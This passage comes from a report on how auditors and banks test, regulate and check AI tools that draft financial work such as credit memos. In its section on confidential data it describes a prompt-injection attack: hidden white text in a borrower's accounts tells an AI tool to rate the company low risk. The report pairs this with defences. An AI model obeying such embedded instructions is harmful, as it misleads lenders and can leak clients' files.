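CalCPA explains that, under the changes to AS 2301, when a tool picks out items during a test of details (a check of individual transactions or balances), the auditor must investigate whether those items, alone or together, point to misstatements or weak controls. The PCAOB also specifies that an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each of them. For example, using a tool to scan contracts when planning the audit does not automatically provide evidence about the revenue from those contracts. CalCPA adds that PCAOB inspectors have criticised firms that used AI to find unusual ledger entries without documenting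 what data it used, and that this lack of documentation counts as a deficiency even if the tool's answer was correct.

### The international revision

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the standards on which the UK and many other countries base their own. Its revision of ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, is still a proposal, so auditors continue to follow the existing standard. The IAASB published the draft on 5 August 2026, along with drafts of two related standards, and is accepting comments until 15 December (IAASB, 2026). It aims to finalise the standards in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). They would take effect for periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so for a company with a calendar financial year, they would probably first apply to the audit of its 2030 accounts.

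The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now only have to consider. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor decides which of these matter for the purpose. For example, the main concern may be authenticity for a bank statement, but is more likely to be bias for a management forecast.

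The draft keeps the existing emphasis on the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces. It clarifies that this includes outside information that the company has processed into its own system, which would cover the converted bank feed. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, so loading a contract into an AI tool's index would not be enough.

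The IAASB chose principles over rules for particular technologies because technology changes quickly. This is reasonable, since a standard approved in 2027 may first apply to 2030 accounts. But it leaves firms with little practical detail, and the AUASB notes that the IAASB decided against specific documentation requirements in ISA 500. The draft has an appendix on using technological tools, and the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) describes four guides in preparation on managing the quality of AI-enabled tools. The IAASB plans to approve the full series by June 2027.

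### BCBS 239 and the banks

Banks have had longer to prepare, because the Basel Committee published BCBS 239, a set of principles on gathering and reporting risk data, in January 2013. Eleven of the 14 principles were for systemically important banks, which had three years to comply, and three were for their supervisors (Kutler, 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*). The Committee cannot make law, so the principles bind a bank only through its own country's rules and supervisors. They cover matters such as governance, accuracy, completeness and timeliness. In practice, a bank should be able to add up everything one borrower owes to all the bank's subsidiaries, and do it quickly in a crisis.

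Few banks have managed this fully. In the Committee's latest progress report, from 2023, only two of the 31 banks assessed complied with every principle, and no principle had full compliance at every bank. Kutler also cites PwC's calculation that the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by just 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. Forvis Mazars (2024), an accounting and consulting firm, found that more banks complied fully with the governance principle in 2022 than in 2019, yet the average governance rating fell, so some of the other banks' ratings must have dropped. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy and clarity of risk reports also fell.

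Those ratings are now four years old, and banks may have improved since. The Basel Committee gave no new ratings in its January 2026 newsletter, which it describes as information and not new guidance. It said that data lineage remains a challenge because of old systems, scattered data and the cost of keeping the records up to date, and that the quality of AI output depends on the quality of the data.

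A bank that cannot trace a figure through its own systems will not be able to trace it into an AI memo. The bank does not have to repair all its data before it uses any AI tool, because a credit memo depends on a few dozen figures and the bank can establish where those came from first. Where it knows that a source is weak, it can follow the Basel Committee's sensible advice on compensating controls and treat the resulting data with more caution.

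### Wrong dates, versions and units

Outdated filings are a particular problem for tools that use retrieval. The search component looks for passages similar in meaning to the question, and a company's annual reports often repeat the same sentences from year to year. A question about current debt can therefore return the 2023 note as easily as the 2025 one. The tool should filter documents by period before it searches, and the firm should mark old versions as superseded.

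Restated figures are harder to control because the right version depends on the task. Suppose a company reported revenue of £100 million for 2024, later restated it to £92 million, and then reported £101 million for 2025. Revenue growth in 2025 is 1% using the original figure and 9.8% using the restated one. An analyst comparing the two years usually wants the restated figure, since it puts both years on the same basis. An analyst studying how investors reacted to the 2024 results needs the original. The firm should keep both figures, with their publication dates, and tell the tool which one the task requires.

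Selecting documents by publication date also prevents look-ahead, the use of information that nobody had at the date under analysis. Look-ahead makes an investment strategy look better on past data than it could have been at the time. If a tool is asked what an investor should have done on 31 January 2025, it should read only documents published by that day. Selecting by financial year would include the 2024 accounts, which most companies had not yet published.

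Errors of currency and unit often come from the way software splits documents. In the loan example, the figure is 48,600 and the heading above it is "£000". If the software puts the heading in a different passage, the model may report revenue of £48,600 instead of £48.6 million. Currency errors are harder to notice. Adding €10 million to £20 million without converting gives a meaningless total of 30 million; at €1 to £0.85, the correct sum is £28.5 million. The safest remedy is to store the currency and unit beside every number and have a calculator do the conversion, using a recorded exchange rate and date.

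### Confidential data and hidden instructions

When an employee pastes a client's accounts into a public chatbot, the data leaves the firm, which may then have no control over who keeps it. The FRC mentions the risk of putting client data into cloud-based AI tools but leaves it outside its guidance, which covers only audit quality. CalCPA refers US accountants to the confidentiality rule in the AICPA's professional code and advises them to check a supplier's security before putting client data into its tool. In the UK, data protection law also applies if the files contain personal data, as payroll records do.

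A firm's contract with the supplier should specify how long the supplier keeps the data, whether it uses the data to train models, and which other companies can see the data. The firm can also remove names before it sends anything, but this gives limited protection because a company's exact revenue and industry are often enough to identify it.

Incoming documents can also contain instructions meant to manipulate the tool, which security specialists call prompt injection. For example, a borrower could put white text on a white page of its accounts, instructing any AI tool to describe the company as low risk. A person would not see this text, but the software that extracts text from the page would pick it up. The attack can work because the model receives the firm's instructions and the borrower's document as one stream of text and does not always distinguish between them.

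Firms can search for hidden text by comparing the visible page with the extracted words, and can instruct the model to treat documents only as data. Neither precaution is certain to work, so limits on what the tool can do matter more. A successful attack on a tool that can write only to a drafts folder produces a misleading draft, but if the tool can also send emails, the same attack could send out another client's files.

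### When nobody can inspect the training data

These controls all apply to documents that the firm supplies. The model also draws on what it learned in training, and the FRC accepts that an audit firm usually cannot obtain the training data from the developer. In its earlier guidance, *AI in audit* (2025), the FRC also recognised that some information about outside tools may be impossible to get. The firm may need to test more, as with any component it cannot inspect.

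The firm can reduce its dependence on training data by supplying the relevant documents through retrieval and telling the model to answer only from them. It should then test whether the model does so, for example by changing a figure in a test copy of the accounts from £48.6 million to £46.8 million. If the memo still gives £48.6 million, the figure came from the model's training data. The firm can also remove the accounts and see whether the tool reports that the figure is missing or supplies one anyway. Large listed companies make the best test cases, because a model is much more likely to have learned their figures than those of a small private borrower.

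Filtering documents by date does not remove what a model learned about past events in training. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. A model whose training data covers the failure might produce a cautious analysis of the bank as at December 2022, even if it receives only documents from 2022. Removing the bank's name may not help if the figures are recognisable. Only events that took place after the model's training data ends can fairly test its ability to forecast.

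Some firms also fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. They can inspect this data, and the FRC suggests that they evaluate it when they certify the tool. But fine-tuning can make the model worse at other tasks and make the developer's tests less reliable as a guide to how it will perform. Even if a firm doesn't fine-tune the model, the supplier may replace it with a new version trained on different data, which the firm cannot inspect either. The FRC therefore recommends monitoring updates and controlling whether and how they reach the tool. Without that control, a firm cannot know whether its staff are using the model it tested.

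## Testing a tool before staff rely on it

UK audit firms must do some testing of their own. The binding standard ISQM (UK) 1 requires them to set quality objectives for the technology that audit teams use, from obtaining or developing it to maintaining it, but doesn't prescribe a testing method. The FRC describes one in its non-binding guidance, and most of it would suit a bank or fund manager equally well. The firm defines what the tool will be used for, collects cases with known answers, sets a tolerance for errors, tests the parts and then the whole tool, runs a pilot, approves the tool and continues to monitor it.

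### Building the test

Suppose a bank wants a tool that reads a borrower's annual accounts and calculates interest cover for a credit memo. The bank's old loan files are a good source of test cases, because a credit analyst has already calculated the figure in each one. But analysts make mistakes too, and if one in a hundred of their answers is wrong, a perfect tool will seem to fail one case in a hundred. Two people should therefore rework each case separately and settle any differences before the test.

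The FRC suggests four kinds of test case. For the interest cover tool they might look like this:

| Kind of case | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | A company with one bank loan, one currency and a 12-month year |
| Edge | A borrower that paid no interest, so the calculation would divide by zero; a 15-month accounting period |
| Diverse | A charity, a farm, a shipping group, a poorly scanned set of accounts |
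| Known weakness | Accounts that omit the interest figure, to see whether the tool invents one |

The test includes diverse cases because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will do badly. There may be no reason to think the tool will struggle with farms, but the bank should find out whether it does before a farmer applies for a loan.

A language model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so testing each case once isn't enough. If the tool gets a certain case right nine times in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of exposing the problem, and five runs have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵).

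Calculated figures are easy to mark, but prose is harder, and the FRC recommends structured criteria to reduce bias and inconsistency among markers. Before reading a tool's summary of board minutes, testers could list the matters that any competent auditor would expect to see and use that list as the criteria.

The firm should also keep some test cases hidden from the people who write the prompts. In the FRC's example of the minutes tool, the imaginary firm improved its prompts after early tests exposed faults. The new prompts will naturally do well on the minutes used to improve them, so the firm can only tell whether the tool itself got better by testing it on minutes the prompt writers have never seen.

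### Tolerance, parts and whole

The FRC leaves the tolerance to professional judgement and says that it concerns both the number of errors and the significance of each. The bank might accept rounding differences in 2% of cases but no false report that a borrower meets a loan condition. It should write down its tolerance before it sees the results, when nobody has a reason to argue for a particular number.

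The order was less tidy in the minutes example. The firm learned from early tests what kinds of error to expect, decided how much human review those errors called for, and set the tolerance based on that review. Had it not required auditors to read the minutes themselves, it would have tolerated fewer errors. There is a real risk that a firm working in this order will choose a tolerance its tool already meets. The cases the firm kept back are a partial safeguard, since it can fix the tolerance before running the tool on them.

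Testing the components separately helps the firm find the weak one. Suppose the interest cover tool finds the right page in 98% of accounts, copies the right figures from that page in 99% and applies the right formula in 99.5%. Each step would meet a 2% error tolerance. If the failures are independent, all three steps succeed in 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 96.5% of cases, so the complete tool's 3.5% error rate exceeds the tolerance. The error rate may be higher still if one step mishandles another's output, which only a test of the complete tool can reveal.

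The FRC's tool for selecting sales contracts shows how thorough testing can be. The firm tests the language model with each prompt separately, on contracts that vary in sector, terminology and number of risk signs. It includes deliberately ambiguous cases to check that the model refers them to a person. The testers also calculate whether real and hypothetical combinations of risk signs would reach the score for selection, and ask the accounting specialists whether the result makes sense. Then they test the whole tool on a representative range of contracts.

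### How much a clean result proves

A tool that makes no errors in 300 cases may still have an error rate of about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A tool with an error rate of 0.99% would still pass a 300-case test with no errors about one time in twenty. For tests of other sizes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the error rate that would be missed this often.

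With two errors in 200 cases, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be three times as high. The calculation now has to include the chances of no errors, one error and two errors:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ + 200*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸ = 0.05

The solution is about 3.1%. Both figures are one-sided limits at 95% confidence, meaning that if a firm calculated such limits for many tools, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above their tools' true error rates.

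The same formula, used in reverse, shows how many cases a firm needs.

| To show that the error rate is below | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest test often costs more than it saves, because good tools are likely to fail it. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% is within a 1% limit, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. If the firm uses 628 cases and allows two errors, the chance rises to only 39%. To approve good tools reliably at a 1% limit, a firm will need well over a thousand cases. Many firms will find it cheaper to accept a looser limit and add human review.

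Repeating the test until the tool passes makes the result unreliable. A tool exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with new cases each time.

### When the calculation does not apply

All of this assumes that the firm drew its cases at random from the work the tool will do, and that an error in one case does not make an error in another more likely. Edge cases are not a random sample, because somebody picked them for their difficulty. Mixing them with ordinary cases produces a percentage that does not estimate the tool's error rate in that work. It is better to use one random set to measure the error rate and another set to find weaknesses, and to report the results separately.

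The second condition fails when testers count claims instead of documents. Suppose a test covers 300 claims from five memos of 60 claims each. If the tool misread a heading in one memo, a dozen of its claims may be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per memo and *ρ* measures how far errors cluster. Even with a modest *ρ* of 0.05, the 300 claims provide only as much information as about 76 independent ones, and finding no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to nearly 4% instead of 1%. OpenAI's Codex made errors that clustered in this way in the memo study by Luo and colleagues.

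Rare problems need a different sample. Suppose that 2% of a company's contracts carry a revenue risk. A tool that marks every contract as safe will be right 98% of the time but find none of the risky ones. A random test of 300 contracts would contain about six risky ones, and finding all six would still be consistent with a tool that misses 39% of them. The tool would have to find 59 out of 59 risky contracts to show a miss rate below 5%. The firm would have to review nearly 3,000 randomly chosen contracts to collect that many, so it will probably gather known problem contracts from past audits instead. The result then holds for problems like those that auditors found before, which may be the easier ones to find.

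### What public benchmarks add

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can compare AI tools. Several from 2026, including *MBABench-2.0*, *FrontierFinance* and *FinVerify*, use tasks similar to an analyst's work, and a bank can use their findings to design its own tests. In *FinVerify*, wrong definitions and methods caused far more errors than arithmetic did. A bank should therefore include plenty of cases that depend on a definition, such as whether the profit used to calculate interest cover includes a one-off gain from selling a building.

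A tool's error rate at a firm, however, can differ greatly from its error rate on a benchmark simply because the mix of tasks is different. Suppose a tool gets 2% of simple questions and 20% of difficult ones wrong. Its error rate will be 3.8% on a benchmark where a tenth of the questions are difficult, but 11% at a firm where half of them are.

Whether testers mark each claim or each memo matters just as much. In the Luo study, Codex's error rate was far lower per claim than per memo, and a salesperson would presumably quote the rate per claim.

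The firm's tool also differs from the system in the benchmark. Even if the underlying model is the same, the prompts, documents and search component are different. Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Benchmarks are useful for choosing two or three models to test, but they are a poor reason to skip the test. The FRC similarly considers external assurance valuable, but it may not replace the firm's own testing for its own use.

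### Pilot and approval

In a pilot, which the FRC calls limited deployment, a few teams use the tool before the firm has fully certified it. The FRC notes that these teams often perform the old procedure in full alongside the new one, because the training and the prompt library may not be ready.

During a pilot, the analyst should follow the old procedure before seeing the tool's output, because an analyst who has seen the tool's interest cover of 3.1 is likely to arrive at 3.1. Suppose an analyst and the tool work separately on 80 loan files and disagree on seven. A senior colleague examines those seven and finds that the tool was wrong in three and the analyst in four. The bank has now found errors by both, but it would miss any file on which they made the same mistake.

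The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify their automated tools. It found that pilots were common and that some firms ran them on lower-risk audits of companies that are not public interest entities, a category that includes listed companies and banks. This protects the public during the pilot, but because these audits are easier, the results may overstate how well the tool would perform on harder ones.

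All six firms had a certification process that tested whether a tool worked as intended and gave reliable results. At some firms, the process was less mature and had no written policy to support it. Most firms put every centrally certified tool through the same process, regardless of risk. Some exempted tools used by only a few teams and left those teams to check them. Some older tools had never been through formal certification.

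Only two firms used the certification form to record a tool's limitations or restrictions. The others said they covered these in training and guidance. Leaving them off the form is a weakness, because a person who approves a tool should know what it cannot do, and the next person to consider a wider use will look for this in the approval.

The review describes the firms in 2024, when their generative AI tools were mostly chatbots and other productivity aids. The firms were already planning to add AI checks to their certification. They have since had two years to do so, and the FRC's 2026 guidance gives them much more to work from.

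### Monitoring and retesting

Monitoring was the weakest of the practices the FRC reviewed. Firms generally tracked only their more popular tools, mainly to count the teams using them, often for licensing. No firm formally measured how its tools affected audit quality.

The 2026 guidance suggests monitoring the quality and consistency of outputs, patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour. One simple method is to have somebody rework a random sample every month. Suppose a tool normally errs in 1% of cases. The firm reworks 50 outputs a month and investigates if it finds three or more errors. It will have a false alarm in about one month in seventy. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the firm has a 46% chance of noticing within a month and a 71% chance within two. A firm that needs to know sooner must rework more outputs. It should also not rely on complaints from users, because they report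 only the errors they see.

The FRC lists reasons to certify a tool again:

- an update to a component or an input that materially changes the tool's performance
- a materially different use
- problems that appear in practice
- a change in standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies
- the passage of time.

In 2024 most of the six firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on its owner to notice the change. Two firms asked tool owners to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed. One recertified every tool at least every three years. That is a long interval for a tool built on a language model, because the supplier may release several new models in a single year.

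After an update, the firm should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case, because the two versions can make the same number of errors but on different cases. If each version gets six of 300 cases wrong, for example, the new one may have fixed five of the old errors and introduced five others, one of which confuses thousands with millions. The firm can then decide whether to wait, add a check on units or, if its contract allows, refuse the update.

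### The US guidance of April 2026

Banks have formally tested models for much longer than audit firms have, and they call the main step validation. On 17 April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced both the guidance that had governed this work since 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, and in OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

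The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It has three parts to validation:

- **Conceptual soundness** asks whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. Where the theory is hard to examine, the bank can compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares what the model produced with what really happened, for example predicted and actual loan defaults.
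- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

Validation generally takes place before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to those concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that buys a model should still validate it, even when the supplier won't reveal the code. The guidance also says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on where the validators sit in the organisation. It still calls for critics who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed.

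Most of this would be useful for testing a memo-writing tool, but the guidance does not cover such tools. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also suggests that these tools are excluded, since it covers complex methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", and a paragraph about a borrower's prospects is not a quantitative estimate. If a credit memo combines a probability of default calculated by a conventional machine-learning model with text written by a language model, the guidance applies to the probability but not to the text.

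The exclusion is awkward because the excluded tools are in some ways harder to validate. Staff can use a general assistant for many different tasks, whereas a credit scoring model does one job. Four days before the guidance appeared, *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose bots. The regulators' caution is still understandable, since detailed advice on a technology that changes every few months might soon have been wrong.

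Even for the models it covers, the guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Another footnote adds that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for omitting outcomes analysis, but regulators could act if the bank makes bad loans because nobody noticed that its model had stopped working. Under the guidance, banks should use their ordinary risk management to determine the controls for tools it does not cover. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

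In April the OCC said that the three regulators would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk, including generative and agentic AI. The request does not seem to have appeared by early December. In late September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The OCC's November framework for examiners does discuss these tools. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it treats some model risk principles as potentially instructive for them, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to tools whose answers vary and that change continuously.

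### The UK principles for banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took a broader approach in supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and effective a year later. The statement has five principles: identify models and classify them by risk, govern them, develop and use them properly, validate them independently, and limit the harm when they perform poorly.

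| | US guidance, April 2026 | PRA principles |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly for** | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital |
| **Output of a "model"** | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output |
| **Generative AI** | Excluded | No exclusion |
| **Validation** | Rigour matters more than organisational structure | Independent validation is a principle in its own right |
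| **Force** | Guidance; non-compliance alone brings no criticism | Supervisory expectations, which are not rules |

A UK bank would find it hard to argue that its memo-writing tool is not a model under the PRA's definition. A language model is a statistical method that turns input into output, and the definition covers output in words, although the PRA wrote it before most banks had put language models to serious use and did not have credit memos in mind.

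The PRA also expects a senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk, and expects banks to satisfy themselves that bought-in models have been validated to their own standard. Such validation is hard when a bank cannot inspect how the supplier built and trained the model. A practical answer is to restrict the model's use where its weaknesses remain, which the PRA's fifth principle allows. For example, the bank could let the tool draft the memo's financial history but not its forecast.

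## Checking figures, sources and reasoning in the output

Testing gives a bank an error rate for its tool but doesn't show which of this week's memos are wrong, so the bank has to check each one. Software can do part of this before a person reads the memo, but no kind of check can find every error.

### A credit memo with three errors

Take an invented credit memo for a packaging company that wants a larger loan. It makes three claims:

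- **Growth.** Revenue rose from £398.1m to £412.6m, which the memo calls growth of 4.6%. The correct figure is 3.6%.
- **Debt.** Net debt (borrowings minus cash) is £183.6m and EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) is £61.2m. The memo gives the ratio as 3.0, within the existing loan's limit of 3.25. But the loan agreement counts leases as debt, and the company has £24.5m of them. The ratio is really 3.4, so the company has breached the limit.
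- **Outlook.** The memo forecasts that demand will grow by 5% a year and cites a trade association report. The report does not exist.

The debt error is the hardest to catch. It is also the most serious, because a lender that knew of the breach might refuse the new loan or change its terms.

| Check | Growth of 4.6% | Ratio of 3.0 | Invented report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalculation** | Caught | Missed: the division is right | Not tested |
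| **Totals and ranges** | Missed: 4.6% is plausible | Missed: 3.0 is plausible | Not tested |
| **Tracing figures to the accounts** | Missed: both revenues are genuine | Missed: both inputs are genuine | Not tested |
| **Reading the loan agreement** | Not tested | Caught | Not tested |
| **Looking for the cited source** | Not tested | Missed: the accounts exist | Caught |
| **Repeated runs** | Caught if the slip is random | Missed if every run leaves out leases | Caught if the runs cite different reports |
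| **Second model** | Probably caught | Caught only if it reads the agreement | Caught only if it can search for the report |

### Recalculation

Ordinary code is better than a language model at checking arithmetic because it gives the same answer every time. The code takes the inputs from the accounts, applies the formula and compares its result with the memo's. Here it divides 412.6 by 398.1, subtracts 1 and gets growth of 3.64%. The memo's 4.6% is almost one percentage point higher, far more than rounding could explain.

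The tolerance needs to allow for rounding in both the growth rate and the two revenues. Rounding the growth rate to one decimal place can move it up to 0.05 points from the exact value. Because the revenues are also rounded, the exact growth could be anything from 3.62% to 3.67%, so a correct memo might give 3.7%. A check that allowed a difference of only 0.05 points from 3.64% would reject it.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks answers to questions about US company filings. It takes its inputs from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to reported figures, which record what each figure measures, its period and its unit. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of documented definitions, never from the answer being checked. If it cannot establish the inputs or the formula, it gives no verdict.

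The researchers compared VeriFin with a language model asked to judge the same answers. Of the answers that Qwen3-30B, an open model, gave to 600 questions, the judge accepted 166 correct ones and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct ones and no wrong ones. VeriFin also accepted no answer known to be wrong in the other tests, which covered six answering models and three sets of questions.

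VeriFin also raised false alarms. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, got only three of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin caught all three errors but also rejected 37 correct answers, so a person investigating its rejections would usually find nothing wrong. A bank should therefore care more about its checker's false alarms when the tool being checked is more accurate.

### Rules for totals and ranges

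Some checks need only the output. Assets should equal liabilities plus equity, the parts of a table should add up to its total, and a ratio should fall within a plausible range. The FRC suggests putting such rules in an output schema, a list of conditions that software applies to a component's output. A range rule would catch 46% growth caused by a lost decimal point, but a range narrow enough to reject 4.6% would also reject the growth figures of many healthy companies.

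*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested how well rules for totals and consistency detect errors in financial statements. It used the statements of 43 large US companies and 1,942 altered copies, each with one wrong figure. Fifteen rules caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms. They caught every error in the links between statements, such as a net income figure that differed between the income statement and the cash flow statement, but only 14% of the errors in comparisons between years. At the strictest setting, the size of the error made little difference, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure.

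Adding more rules did not solve the problem. With 30 rules the checker caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the extra rules assumed that the visible items added up to the total, but in shortened statements they often don't.

Language models made the same mistake. Panda gave 14 of them a checklist and asked them to find inconsistencies, and nine flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as inconsistent. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with current assets of $35.0 billion. The sum was right, but the statement did not list Cisco's other current assets. The checklist may have encouraged such errors, so a different prompt could give better results.

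One model, Claude Sonnet 4, found every error without a false alarm, but some of the altered figures had decimals that no real company would print. When Panda rounded those figures like the rest of the accounts, the model found 79% of the errors.

### Tracing a figure to its passage

If the tool must cite a permanent passage code for every fact, software can confirm that the code exists and that the figure appears in the passage. The FRC expects this requirement to make the tool less likely to invent facts, and the citation shows a reviewer where to look. The tool can also quote the words it relies on, so that software can search for them in the source. *FinVerify* discards any quotation it cannot find there.

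A figure can appear in a source and still be the wrong answer to the question. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about US filings. One question was how many Take-Two Interactive shares the investment group Point72 held. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which a filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645.

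For each claim, Zhu and colleagues checked whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source, whether the number meant what the agent said it meant, and whether the cited source supported both.

| Share of claims that passed | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits and arithmetic** | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| **Meaning** | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| **Support from the cited source** | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |

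Between 68% and 82% of the failing claims had the right digits but the wrong meaning. This includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which the scoring method counted as an error of meaning. Without those cases, the share was 54% to 72%. The agents could search only a fixed set of real filings, so the results do not measure how often they would invent a source.

The scoring program also needed checking, and Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault when they first reviewed it. Fixing these faults raised Claude's pass rate for meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers had not changed. A bank that skipped this review might have rejected a good tool.

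### Reading the agreement

The memo's debt ratio is an error of meaning. The £183.6m is in the accounts and really is the company's net debt by a common definition, but it is not debt as the loan agreement defines it. To find the error, someone has to open the agreement, read the definition and add the leases:

(183.6 + 24.5) / 61.2 = 3.4

At a limit of 3.25 times EBITDA, the company could have up to £198.9m of debt, but it has £208.1m. The reader should also check how the agreement defines EBITDA, since a lender and borrower can agree their own version of that too. In this example, the agreement's definition gives the same £61.2m.

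A more elaborate calculator would not help if it used the usual definition, because it would confirm the ratio of 3.0. But a person needs to read the agreement's definition only once. The bank can then store it with the loan and have code apply it to every later memo until someone amends the agreement. Similarly, if a question defines a ratio, *FinVerify* uses that definition instead of the standard one.

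Agents can choose the wrong definition even when they have the right figures. In one of the answers that *FinVerify* draws on, an agent calculated one division's share of revenue at Caterpillar, the machinery maker. The agent had retrieved both total company revenue and the revenue of the reportable segments. It divided by total company revenue and got 19.1%, when it should have divided by the revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%.

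A reviewer also has to read the reasoning and ask whether each conclusion would follow even if every figure were right. Another agent correctly calculated that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, but called this "the majority". It then concluded that the schedule minimised near-term pressure on Apple's cash. Code can compare a word such as "majority" or "increase" with the number beside it, but checking the conclusion about cash is much harder to automate.

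Correcting a figure can also undermine a conclusion elsewhere. If the packaging memo recommends the loan because the company is within its limit, changing 3.0 to 3.4 removes the basis for the recommendation. Automatic rewriting can also introduce new errors. *FinGround* (2026) reports that when an earlier correction method rewrote calculated claims the same way as other claims, 34% of the rewrites contained new hallucinations. The bank should therefore run all the checks again after any correction.

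### Finding the cited source

An invented report is easy to catch if the tool may cite only documents in the bank's own store, because the report will have no passage code. If the tool may also cite outside sources, a person or program has to search the publisher's catalogue for the title. A missing title is strong evidence that the report was invented, but not proof, since the publisher may have renamed the report or sold it only to subscribers. A sensible rule is that whoever submits the memo must produce the document or delete the claim.

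A cited report may exist and still not support the sentence that cites it. "Demand will grow by 5% a year" could come from a forecast for another country, or from the most optimistic of three scenarios. The checker has to split the sentence into its parts (the rate, the market and the period) and look for each one in the cited passage.

*FinGround* automates this. It breaks an answer into single claims, sorts them into six types and checks each type differently. For example, it recalculates ratios and looks up regulations. The test gave every system the same documents, because such systems often do better partly by finding better ones. Claim-by-claim checking still cut the hallucination rate by a further 68% to 76%.

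Even so, much of a typical memo can't be confirmed automatically. The software that Luo and colleagues used on their investment memos fully confirmed only 37% to 47% of the claims, depending on the agent. It partly confirmed many others and set aside some, such as opinions, that it could not check directly. Between 5% and 11% were factual claims that it could neither confirm nor refute. An unconfirmed claim is therefore not necessarily false, and a bank that deleted every unconfirmed sentence would lose a lot of sound analysis.

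### Repeated runs

A bank can run the same task several times and compare the answers. The FRC suggests this to reduce the effect of chance on a model's output. It works well against random errors. If a model miscalculates growth in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, at least two of three runs will be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs makes a habitual error more likely. If the model leaves leases out of a ratio in nine runs out of ten, the majority of three runs will be wrong 97.2% of the time, and their agreement will make the wrong ratio look more reliable. When the answers differ, the bank should look at the minority answer, which may come from the only run that applied the definition.

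Using different models for the runs helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

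### Criticism by a second model

A second model can read prose, which ordinary code cannot, and it costs much less than a human reviewer. The FRC's guidance gives this reason for using one: "Different LLM models may have different capabilities and biases". It adds that a model can usefully review even its own work if the new prompt gives it different priorities.

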